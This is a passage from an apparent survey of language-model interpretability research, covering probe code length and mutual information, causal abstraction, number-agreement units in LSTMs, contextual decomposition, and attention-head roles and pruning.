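| Embedding | Control | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| First | Real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| First | Control | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| Second | Real | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| Second | Control | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

On the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate with random labels than with real ones. This makes sense because an embedding identifies its word, which is all the control task requires. But memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes a larger probe or more data, and both codes are well over 1.5 times as long for the random labels as for the real ones. On the hidden layers, they are about five times as long or more.

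The variational method also pruned the probe more heavily for the real task than for the control task. On ELMo's first layer, it left 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real task, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task.

Code length was also steadier than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs, with one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units in each. On the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the control task than for the real task in eight of the ten designs, while both codes were shorter for the real task in all ten. Even a different random starting point could change which of ELMo's hidden layers gave the more accurate probe. The first layer led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one starting point, and the second led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. The difference in code length between the two layers remained large.

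ELMo's first layer scores better than its second for parts of speech on code length but worse on selectivity. Both measures were meant to correct accuracy, but they measure different properties. A layer has low selectivity when individual words are easy to recognise from it, yet a probe can still learn the real labels from that layer with a short code length.

In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embedding layer and replaced all the weights above it with random matrices. They compared this network with the trained one on seven tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, now with over two million labels, the probe's accuracy on the first hidden layer was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one. The difference was much clearer in the length of the online code, which was 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one.

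The random network still did far better than the embedding layer alone, which needed 462,000 bits. About 60% of the trained network's saving over the embeddings therefore came from mixing in the surrounding words, which a network with random weights also does. Researchers still need to compare a trained network's code length with a random network's, because a short code alone is not evidence that a network has learned grammar.

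The two codes agree well but not completely. On the second layer, the variational code for coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing) was slightly shorter with the random network (54,300 bits) than with the trained one (56,800 bits), while the online code was clearly shorter with the trained network. The codes also ranked ELMo's two hidden layers differently on two of the seven tasks, recognising names and classifying relations. These differences are small, and code length seems reliable for large contrasts but less so for close rankings.

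### Information in the hidden state and in the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, began by asking what a probe should measure. Their answer was mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty directly, because that would require the true probability of every label given every hidden state. But a probe's average cross-entropy H_q(T | R) can never be lower than this remainder, so it provides a bound:

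I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The better the probe predicts the labels, the closer the bound comes to the true mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. In terms of mutual information these are the same, because a probe can learn to predict labels only from hidden states that contain information about them.

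They also rejected selectivity as a reason to prefer one probe to another. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that gives each word's label, so maximising selectivity means choosing a probe that is bad at memorising. Yet people memorise much of what they know about words. The control task also gives each word a single label, even though a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

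Their argument then turns against probing itself. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that a computation performed on a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence S, so

I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context. This is very plausible, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. Someone could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from the hidden states, so the hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Under this definition of information, they wrote, looking for syntax in the hidden states is "nonsensical". The proof doesn't depend on BERT's training, so it applies equally to a random network that produces different hidden states for different sentences.

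To have something to measure, they introduced control functions. A control function c deliberately discards part of the hidden state's information, and the gain is what the full hidden state adds:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Their control functions discard the context by mapping each hidden state back to its word and then replacing the word with a vector that is the same in every sentence. One version uses vectors from fastText, which learns a single vector per word from large amounts of text.

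They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. FastText vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits and BERT to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. For parts of speech, BERT improved on fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% in each. For dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words and depend more on context, BERT improved on fastText in every language. The gain was largest in English, at 12.2%, and below 5% in five languages.

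Some of the estimates cannot be the true values. In Turkish, for example, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −4.2%, but a true gain cannot be negative, because discarding context cannot add information. Pimentel and colleagues explained that with limited training data, the probe on BERT's hidden states fell further short of the ideal than the one on fastText vectors. The estimates therefore partly reflect how hard the information was to extract, which mutual information was supposed to leave out. With perfect probes, the gain would show only how much context helps to determine a word's part of speech, which depends on the language and would be the same for any network that loses no information.

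### Where the two views conflict

The two approaches are mathematically consistent. Voita and Titov show that the hidden states cannot, on average, shorten the message by more than the mutual information. They disagree with Pimentel and colleagues over whether the effort of finding a good probe should count. In the invented example above, if the four classes are equally common, the final probe gives the same estimate of mutual information for both networks, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits per label, but description length favours network A. Likewise, mutual information is in principle the same for ELMo and its random counterpart, so their code lengths differ only because a probe can extract the information more easily from one than from the other.

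The effort needed to extract information seems to be a better measure of what a network has learned than the amount of information present. A sentence already contains all the information about its own grammar, so a network can at most rearrange that information into a more convenient form. The network's later layers are also limited in what they can decode, so they may be unable to use information that only a large, separately trained probe can extract. Pimentel and colleagues partly agreed, calling for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" and citing Voita and Titov's work in that context. Their objection that the number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of its complexity still stands.

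One such definition had just appeared outside linguistics. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of an encrypted military message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but an opponent who can't break the code learns nothing from it. The theory therefore measures information relative to a set V of permitted models, such as all linear probes:

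I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that any model in V can achieve when predicting Y from X. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without access to X. If V includes every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

Under this definition, a network can increase usable information by processing its input. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because processing makes existing information more accessible without creating any. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a complicated non-linear encoding contains a lot of information but very little that a simple model can use. The definition does not settle which models belong in V, however, so linear and non-linear probes can still give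 different answers, each correct for its own set of models. Disagreements between methods also complicate later research on latent language, the language that a model's intermediate states appear to favour.

Pimentel contributed to two further proposals. Pareto probing, also from 2020, measures accuracy and complexity separately and reports the trade-off between them, so a complex probe counts as an improvement only if no simpler probe is as accurate. Researchers therefore do not need to choose a fixed penalty for complexity, but they still have to decide how to measure complexity. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information for an observer who has seen limited data, whereas ordinary mutual information assumes that the true probabilities are known.

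Limited data is also a problem for description length, because the result depends on the amount of data. Suppose that Alice has another 9,000 labels to send in the invented example, still at 0.5 bits each. The totals become 5,300 and 5,480 bits, and network B's disadvantage shrinks from 22.5% to 3.4%. The order can even reverse if B's probe improves more with extra data. If it had reached 0.4 bits per label from the third block on, B would have needed 920 bits for the first 1,000 labels, more than A's 800, but only 4,520 for all 10,000, less than A's 5,300. Comparisons between layers on the same dataset, such as those for ELMo, are valid for that amount of data but may not hold for ten times as much. Raw code lengths from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

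### The same problem in causal abstraction

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same problem can return when researchers intervene on a network, as they do in a framework called causal abstraction. Intervention had seemed to avoid the problem, because a probe's ability to memorise would not matter if changing the hidden state changed the output as predicted. The team came from ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne and included Thomas Hofmann and Pimentel.

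An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's hidden states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the hidden state. For instance, if the algorithm has a variable for whether the subject is plural, replacing the matching part of the hidden state with its value from another sentence should change the verb as the algorithm predicts.

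Researchers usually have to learn the map. For each test, they apply it to a hidden state, replace part of the result with the corresponding part from another input, reverse the map, and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the algorithm's answer. Most studies use only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

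Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem covers changes that copy values from runs on other inputs, and makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
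- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The assumption about distinct inputs plays the same role as in Pimentel's earlier argument about BERT. Because no layer loses information about the input, a sufficiently powerful map can compute any variable in the algorithm and make each swap produce a hidden state that leads to the required output. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy this assumption, if one ignores numerical rounding.

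They then tested whether training could find such maps. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the task Wang and colleagues had studied, predicting which of two names comes next. The candidate algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the name repeated in the second half of the sentence was the first or the second of the pair. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model begins to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map made it match the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Non-linear maps also matched the algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

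Findings about where a network performs a computation can also disappear with more powerful maps. On a simpler task, in which a small network compares two pairs of vectors, linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at the first two. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly at all three, so the computation's apparent location depended on the type of map.

Linear maps did better on the name task. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, and approached 100% only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues acknowledged that this might count in favour of linear maps, but said they could not formally justify this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. The authors recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the network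 encodes the relevant property linearly.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a map learned from examples will work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. A map that captured how the model tracks names in general should not depend on the names used in training, so testing on new words is one practical way to detect a map that performs the computation itself instead of finding it in the model.

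## Number agreement inside recurrent networks: single units and contextual decomposition

Probes and learned maps both add a second model, which may compute part of the result that researchers then credit to the network. Two studies from 2019 avoided this by working with the network's own units and weights. Both used the English LSTM released by Gulordava's team, whose states Giulianelli and colleagues had probed and corrected a year earlier. One group switched off single units to find which ones number agreement depends on. The other split every hidden state arithmetically into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a part due to everything else.

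### Switching off one unit at a time

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues set the activation of each of an LSTM's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, much as neuroscientists study the effects of small brain lesions. The team came from NeuroSpin (a brain-imaging centre near Paris), Facebook AI Research and the University of Amsterdam. Because Wikipedia sentences differ in many ways at once, they also built their own from templates such as "The boy near the car greets the guy", with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

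Two units stood out, 776 and 988, both in the second layer. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10%.

| Start of sentence | All units | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | little change | little change |

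Units 776 and 988 were the only ones whose removal consistently brought accuracy down to around chance in the sentences with an attractor. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, so the team called them the plural unit and the singular unit. Neither made much difference when the verb came directly after the subject or after "most probably". On Linzen's Wikipedia sentences, removing the plural unit cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no similar effect, so the team might well have missed the singular unit without the templates.

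### A circuit of three units

To carry the subject's number past another noun, a unit's gates have to open and close at the right moments. Lakretz and colleagues set out the ideal sequence for the singular unit:

1. At a singular subject, the forget gate drops to 0 and the input gate opens, so a new value replaces the old one.
2. Between subject and verb, the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, so later nouns cannot overwrite the stored value.
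3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's weights to singular and plural verbs differ clearly, so the stored value raises the scores of singular verbs relative to plural ones.

Both units followed this pattern closely, though unit 776 responded to plural subjects instead. The only deviation was that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. The team speculated that this helps with compounds such as "car keys", in which the second noun determines the number.

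The gates also need a signal that a subject's verb has not yet appeared. To find one, the team trained a linear regression to predict from the hidden state how many phrases had begun but not yet ended at each word. It explained 85% of the variance on new sentences. Several units had unusually large weights in this regression. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, consistently rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped right afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between.

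The connections from unit 1150 fit this role. Its weights to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for incoming connections, and its weights to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore preserves the grammatical number stored in those units and blocks new values. At the end of the dependency its activity turns negative, which reverses both effects and allows the number units to store the number of a new subject.

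The team called this arrangement a "neural circuit", a year before Olah's group published its claims about circuits in vision networks. The evidence is stronger for the number units than for unit 1150. Switching off the number units showed directly that agreement depends on them. Switching off any other single unit, including 1150, had no comparable effect. Switching off all the syntax-related units together lowered accuracy on sentences with an attractor, but the claim that 1150 in particular controls the gates rests on its weights and the timing of its activity.

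### The short-range code

The LSTM also has a cruder way of handling number, which explains why it still got agreement right in easy sentences after losing either number unit. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appeared, then tested it at later words. In sentences with an attractor, the classifier worked for a few words, but at the second noun its AUROC fell to about zero, far below chance, so these units had evidently switched to the attractor's number.

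The team identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Switching off all ten together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than switching off random sets of ten. Switching off one unit at a time had not revealed them, because the other nine could still supply the grammatical number. In general, single-unit ablation misses information spread over several units.

Giulianelli and colleagues had concluded from probing that the LSTM had lost the subject's number when it chose the wrong verb. But Lakretz and colleagues observed informally that the two long-range units nearly always held the correct number even in these cases. If so, the network still had the number, but the short-range units outweighed it at the output. Lakretz and colleagues left the interplay between the two kinds of unit to future work.

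### Two subjects at once

A mechanism this small should fail when it has to track the number of two subjects at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the number units have to hold the number of "boy" until "knows", which leaves nothing to carry the number of "farmer" past "fathers" to "watches". The LSTM should therefore get "knows" right and "watches" wrong, even though "knows" is further from its subject.

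In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this in Italian. They used the LSTM from Gulordava's team and trained 19 more on the same text from different random starting points. They first checked whether the mechanism existed in these networks, and in 19 of the 20, the most important unit showed the same gate pattern as in English. In seven of these, a single unit encoded both singular and plural, using values of opposite sign.

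Switching off one unit did not bring accuracy down to chance in any of the Italian networks. In the original Italian LSTM, removing the top unit lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with a singular attractor. Reaching chance required removing two units on average, and always fewer than four. The mechanism is still very sparse, but the English network was a simpler case, with one unit for singular and one for plural. Gender agreement between Italian nouns and adjectives also depended on a few units, and removing three brought accuracy close to chance.

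The nested sentences confirmed the prediction. The LSTM did well on the outer verb. When the two subjects differed in number, it did worse than chance on the inner verb because it mostly made that verb agree with the outer subject. In sentences without the phrase "near the fathers", where the inner verb directly follows its subject, the LSTM still made many errors but did better than chance, presumably because of the short-range units.

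The team then gave the same kinds of sentences to 61 Italian-speaking psychology students in Milan. Each student saw 540 sentences one word at a time, a third of them with an agreement error, and pressed a key when they noticed anything wrong. Like the LSTM, the students made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one. But lengthening the inner dependency, which had hurt the LSTM's performance, did not make the students significantly worse, and they stayed above chance even on the hardest sentences, though only narrowly (p = 0.028). The comparison was not quite even, because the students practised on 40 sentences before each session and received feedback after every trial, while the networks had no such help.

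Early transformers failed on sentences similar to those that defeated the LSTM, although the explanation for the LSTM's failure depends on its gates and does not carry over to them. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". Without "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on "holds". With a phrase of this kind, all four fell below chance when the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a large model outperformed people on almost all the nested structures, so the failure is not inherent to transformers. Later studies of circuits examined how transformers compute agreement, which was largely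 unknown in 2021.

### Splitting a hidden state by its sources

Ablation shows which units the LSTM needs, but not which words a particular prediction draws on. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed at Berkeley and Google, does this by running the LSTM as usual while keeping two accounts. For a chosen phrase, it splits every hidden state and cell state into a part β that comes from the phrase and a part γ that involves anything else:

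hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

Multiplying by the unembedding matrix D splits the scores in the same way, so Dβ is the phrase's contribution to the score of each possible next word. The earlier steps are harder to split because the LSTM applies nonlinear functions such as tanh and multiplies gates by other vectors.

For the curved functions, the method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. With two inputs y₁ and y₂, the share of y₁ is

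L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

Suppose the phrase supplies 1 and the rest of the sentence supplies 0.5, which together give tanh(1.5) = 0.905. If the phrase's input is counted first, it adds tanh(1) = 0.762. If it is counted second, it raises the value from tanh(0.5) = 0.462 to 0.905, which adds 0.443. The phrase's share is the average of these two amounts, 0.602. The same calculation gives 0.303 for the rest of the sentence, and the two shares add up to 0.905. A gate never has more than four inputs, so there are at most 24 orders to average.

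Multiplication creates a different problem. In the product of the input gate i and the candidate g, each factor is now a sum, and multiplying out produces terms that mix the two sources. Here is an invented example for one unit, in which i = 0.6 + 0.2 and g = 0.5 − 0.3:

| | g from the phrase: 0.5 | g from elsewhere: −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| i from the phrase: 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| i from elsewhere: 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

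The four terms add up to 0.16, which is 0.8 × 0.2. The top left term clearly belongs to the phrase and the bottom right one clearly does not, but the arithmetic does not determine where the mixed terms belong. Murdoch and colleagues assigned both to γ, so the phrase contributes 0.30 in this example.

They tested the method on LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Four competing methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative, apparently because the whole phrase is negative. The advantage was smaller for single words. On film reviews, the method's word scores correlated at 0.76 with the weights of a simple word-based classifier, against 0.72 for the best competitor. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, one competitor did better, at 0.56 against 0.52.

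### Singular and masculine defaults

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) let researchers choose how to treat mixed terms. They argued that in number agreement, the subject alone determines the verb's form, but the words in between determine when that information is needed. If a gate driven by those later words lets the subject's information through, the original method does not credit the subject with the result. The Amsterdam group therefore counted a mixed term as part of the phrase's contribution when the content came from the phrase and only the gate came from elsewhere. In the invented example, adding the 0.10 raises the phrase's share from 0.30 to 0.40.

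They also separated out the intercepts, the constants that each gate adds regardless of the input. For each sentence, they kept only one part of the decomposition and checked which verb form it favoured. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs.

| Subject and attractor | Whole LSTM | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
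| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

For plural subjects, the subject alone always gave the correct verb. The intercepts alone almost always gave a singular verb, whatever the subject. The sentence still slightly affects the intercept-only result, because its words control the gates that the intercepts pass through. Jumelet and colleagues called this default reasoning, meaning that the LSTM predicts a singular verb unless a plural noun provides evidence against it. Frequency doesn't explain the default, since the plural forms of these verbs were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones.

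They found a similar default for pronouns, using sentences such as "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him". When both people were women, the LSTM preferred "he" to "she" in only 1.2% of sentences. When one was a man, it preferred "he" in 58.6% of sentences if the man came first and 37.0% if the woman did. The intercepts alone preferred "he" in every sentence. With job titles that are only stereotypically female, such as "nurse" and "housekeeper", the whole LSTM preferred "he" in 84.6% of sentences, so a stereotype was rarely enough to overcome the default. The default pronoun was also the more common one, as "he" appeared nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text.

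The ablation results partly support the singular default. Removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 78.3% even when both nouns were plural, while removing the singular unit hardly mattered when both were singular. In Italian, after losing several top units, the networks chose a singular verb for about nine in ten plural subjects with a singular attractor. Lakretz and colleagues themselves connected their results to the Amsterdam result, though they found no such default for Italian gender.

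The English LSTM's actual errors show the opposite bias, with lower accuracy on singular subjects with a plural attractor (87.2%) than on plural subjects with a singular attractor (92.0%). One likely reason is that the output layer's own intercepts favour plural verbs on average. These intercepts also affect the last column of the table above. When the Amsterdam group removed them as well, the subject alone gave the correct singular verb in 83.5% of sentences with a plural attractor, up from 60.5%. A singular subject therefore does contribute information about the verb, and "default" describes the gates better than it describes the LSTM as a whole.

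### How the rules for dividing credit affect the result

The order of the terms also affects the result. Murdoch and colleagues always put the intercept first because this gave better results on their sentiment task. Jumelet and colleagues realised only after peer review that this gives the intercept a larger share, and switched to averaging over all orders. The figure of 60.5% would have been 14.3% under the old rule. The general pattern survived, as they pointed out, but the size of the effect clearly depends on a choice unrelated to the LSTM.

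The parts of the decomposition always add up to the whole, which can make it look more certain than it is. In *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) measured an error of less than one part in 100,000 when they added the parts back together, but they warned that this check cannot detect contributions assigned to the wrong part. For instance, changing the words outside a phrase may change the share assigned to the phrase itself.

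The contributions the method assigns to words can be a poor match for the model's behaviour. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Wong and colleagues, 2021), a study from Amsterdam and Facebook, extended the method to an LSTM with a single attention head, in English and Dutch. The researchers expected a plural subject to contribute more to the plural form of its verb than to the singular one. In one set of English sentences with three plural nouns, the model chose the correct verb 98.2% of the time, but the subject's contributions matched this expectation in only 2.3% of cases.

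This looks like a singular default, yet the model was accurate on both singular and plural subjects, and Kersten and colleagues left the cause open. Their rules for attention and layer normalisation may have contributed, because they computed the phrase's share as if the rest of the sentence were absent, although both operations depend on all their inputs together. A pattern in the contributions is weak evidence of a default unless ablation or the model's errors also support it.

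### From decomposition to feature interactions

The mixed terms that Murdoch and colleagues had set aside can be interesting in themselves, because they show which words the network combines. Saphra and Lopez, both at Edinburgh, used what the decomposition leaves over to measure this. For two words A and B, they compared the contribution of the pair with the sum of the separate contributions:

interdependence = ‖h_AB − (h_A + h_B)‖ / ‖h_AB‖

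If the LSTM treated the words independently, the measure would be zero. In English text, it was generally higher for words that are close together in the sentence's grammatical structure, even when comparing pairs the same number of words apart. The LSTM therefore tends to combine words according to grammatical structure, though the doubt about credit that Saphra and Lopez themselves raised also applies to this measure.

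All these networks were tiny by later standards. In his Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) recalls that the models he worked with around 2018 were over a thousand times smaller than ChatGPT. Rules written for LSTM gates also cannot be applied directly to a standard transformer.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, kept the interest in interactions and, in some of their methods, the Shapley averaging. They gave up following β and γ through the network. Their methods instead treat the model as a function from input to output, so they work on any architecture. For two tokens i and j, the Shapley interaction index averages the following quantity over sets S of other tokens that stay in the sentence:

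v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

Here v is the model's output when only the listed tokens are present. If each token has the same effect with or without the other, the result is zero. But a model cannot process a missing token, so something must replace it, such as a vector of zeros or a token sampled from other text. This choice of baseline raises much the same difficulty as the choice of mixed terms did in the LSTM.

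To find out which methods to trust, Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, where they knew which symbols had to interact. In one language, a string was correct if its first two symbols matched. They scored each method by how highly it ranked the right pair, with 1 for always ranking it first and about 0.5 for a random ranking. One method, which removes pairs of symbols and measures the change in output, scored 0.49 when the removed symbols were replaced with zeros, 0.53 with symbols from incorrect strings, and 1.00 with symbols from correct strings. In a language of nested round and square brackets, three methods were perfect or nearly so when each removed bracket was replaced with one of the other type. With zeros, the same three scored between 0.56 and 0.68.

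Ordinary language has no obvious equivalent of swapping bracket types. For a more realistic test, Jumelet and Zuidema trained RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it grammatically depends on. The best combination of method and baseline scored 0.757, well above chance, and zeros were now among the better baselines. The interactions matched the grammatical structure only slightly better in sentences that the model judged acceptable, with a correlation of 0.14.

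Results on the artificial languages therefore did not predict which baseline would work on English. Either the methods do not carry over, or RoBERTa relies less on these grammatical links than Jumelet and Zuidema had assumed, and the experiment does not show which. They named this the attribution generalisation problem. The Shapley methods also become impractical for long inputs, because each extra token doubles the number of combinations to test. The RoBERTa experiment was limited to sentences of at most 14 tokens.

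## The roles of attention heads and the flow of attention across layers

A transformer's attention weights show how much a head draws from each position, so they seem to need no decomposition. Researchers first used them to work out what single heads do. It proved harder to use them to trace an output back through several layers to the input tokens.

### Three kinds of head in a translation model

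Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German and French. The team, which included Titov, came from the Russian company Yandex, the universities of Amsterdam and Edinburgh, and elsewhere. In these transformers, an encoder reads the English sentence, with each token drawing on tokens to both its left and right, and a decoder writes the translation. The encoder has six layers of eight heads, and the team wanted to know which of these 48 heads matter and what they do.

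They scored the heads with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the logit of the model's top choice for the next word and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides all its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. For example, if two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. A head's score is its neurons' share of the layer's total relevance, averaged over many predictions.

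In each layer, a few heads scored far above the rest. Voita and colleagues examined what these heads attended to and identified three roles. A positional head gives its largest weight to the token just before or just after the current one at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head finds words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's subject. It counts as syntactic only if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than that of a rule that always picks the most common relative position for that relation. The third role belongs to a single head in the first layer, which attends to the rarest words in the sentence and scored highest in that layer in all four models.

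The evidence for syntactic heads is strong for subjects and objects. In the English–Russian model trained on film and television subtitles, the best head found a verb's subject 77% of the time, against 45% for the positional rule. In the model trained on WMT, a standard collection of translated text, the figures were 45% and 35%. The team suggested that translating subtitles requires more attention to subjects because the form of a Russian verb depends on person, and 53% of subjects in the subtitles are in the first or second person, compared with 9% in WMT. For adjectives and the nouns they modify, the best head beat the rule by only one or two percentage points in three of four comparisons.

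### Removing heads with learned gates

To find out whether the model needed the other heads, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1. Unlike an LSTM's gates, these have the same setting for every sentence. The team then continued training with a penalty for open gates:

L = L_translation + λ Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

The first term is the usual translation loss, the second is the expected number of heads still in use, and λ controls how strongly the loss penalizes keeping heads. Because the number of open gates changes in jumps, it gives training no gradient. The method therefore draws each gate at random from a distribution and trains the probability that it is exactly 0. By the end, nearly all gates were either almost always open or almost always closed, so the team could delete the closed heads.

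Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from the WMT English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score from 29.6 by only 0.15. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. In the subtitle model, which scored 32.4, removing all but four encoder heads lowered the score by 0.25. Pruning the whole WMT model, including the decoder, from 144 heads to 58 reduced its score by 0.24. A new model trained from scratch with the same 58 heads scored 0.65 below the full model, so the extra heads seem to help during training even if the finished model can do without them.

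Pruning removed the specialised attention heads last. When a model trained on subtitles had 17 encoder heads left, they still covered all the roles, but with fewer heads, some positional heads began to track syntax as well. The encoder kept learning during pruning, whereas Lakretz's team had switched off LSTM units without changing anything else. The pruning result therefore shows which roles a small encoder needs, but the surviving heads may have taken over work that other heads did in the original model.

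Later work has supported the general finding that many heads are dispensable. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) links this finding to newer methods that also learn gates over heads and suggest that a head's effect can depend on context and on other heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports that, in a simplified mathematical model, about one head per hidden feature is enough for two modified forms of attention. Circuit researchers, who cite Voita's study in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), have since described heads with much more specific roles.

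### Why attention weights mislead in deep layers

Calling a head "syntactic" assumes that attention to a position is attention to the word there. This is true in the first layer, but by the second, each position already contains information from other words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, a 2019 study from ETH Zurich and Google, Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. They calculated how strongly each hidden state responds to small changes in each input token, and expressed the results as shares that add up to 100%. The input token at the hidden state's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last.

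However, in the last layer, the original word was still the largest single contributor to the hidden state for about 70% of tokens, and a learned linear map could identify the word from that state 93% of the time. Voita's labels may therefore be roughly right, but Brunner and colleagues listed her study among those whose conclusions might need re-examining.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that attention weights are not unique in long texts. In BERT, the vectors that a head adds up span at most 64 dimensions. If the text is sufficiently longer than 64 tokens, some changes to the weights cancel out exactly, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. They proposed "effective attention", which removes the part that cancels. BERT's middle layers appear to attend heavily to the marker that separates sentences, but this pattern disappears in effective attention.

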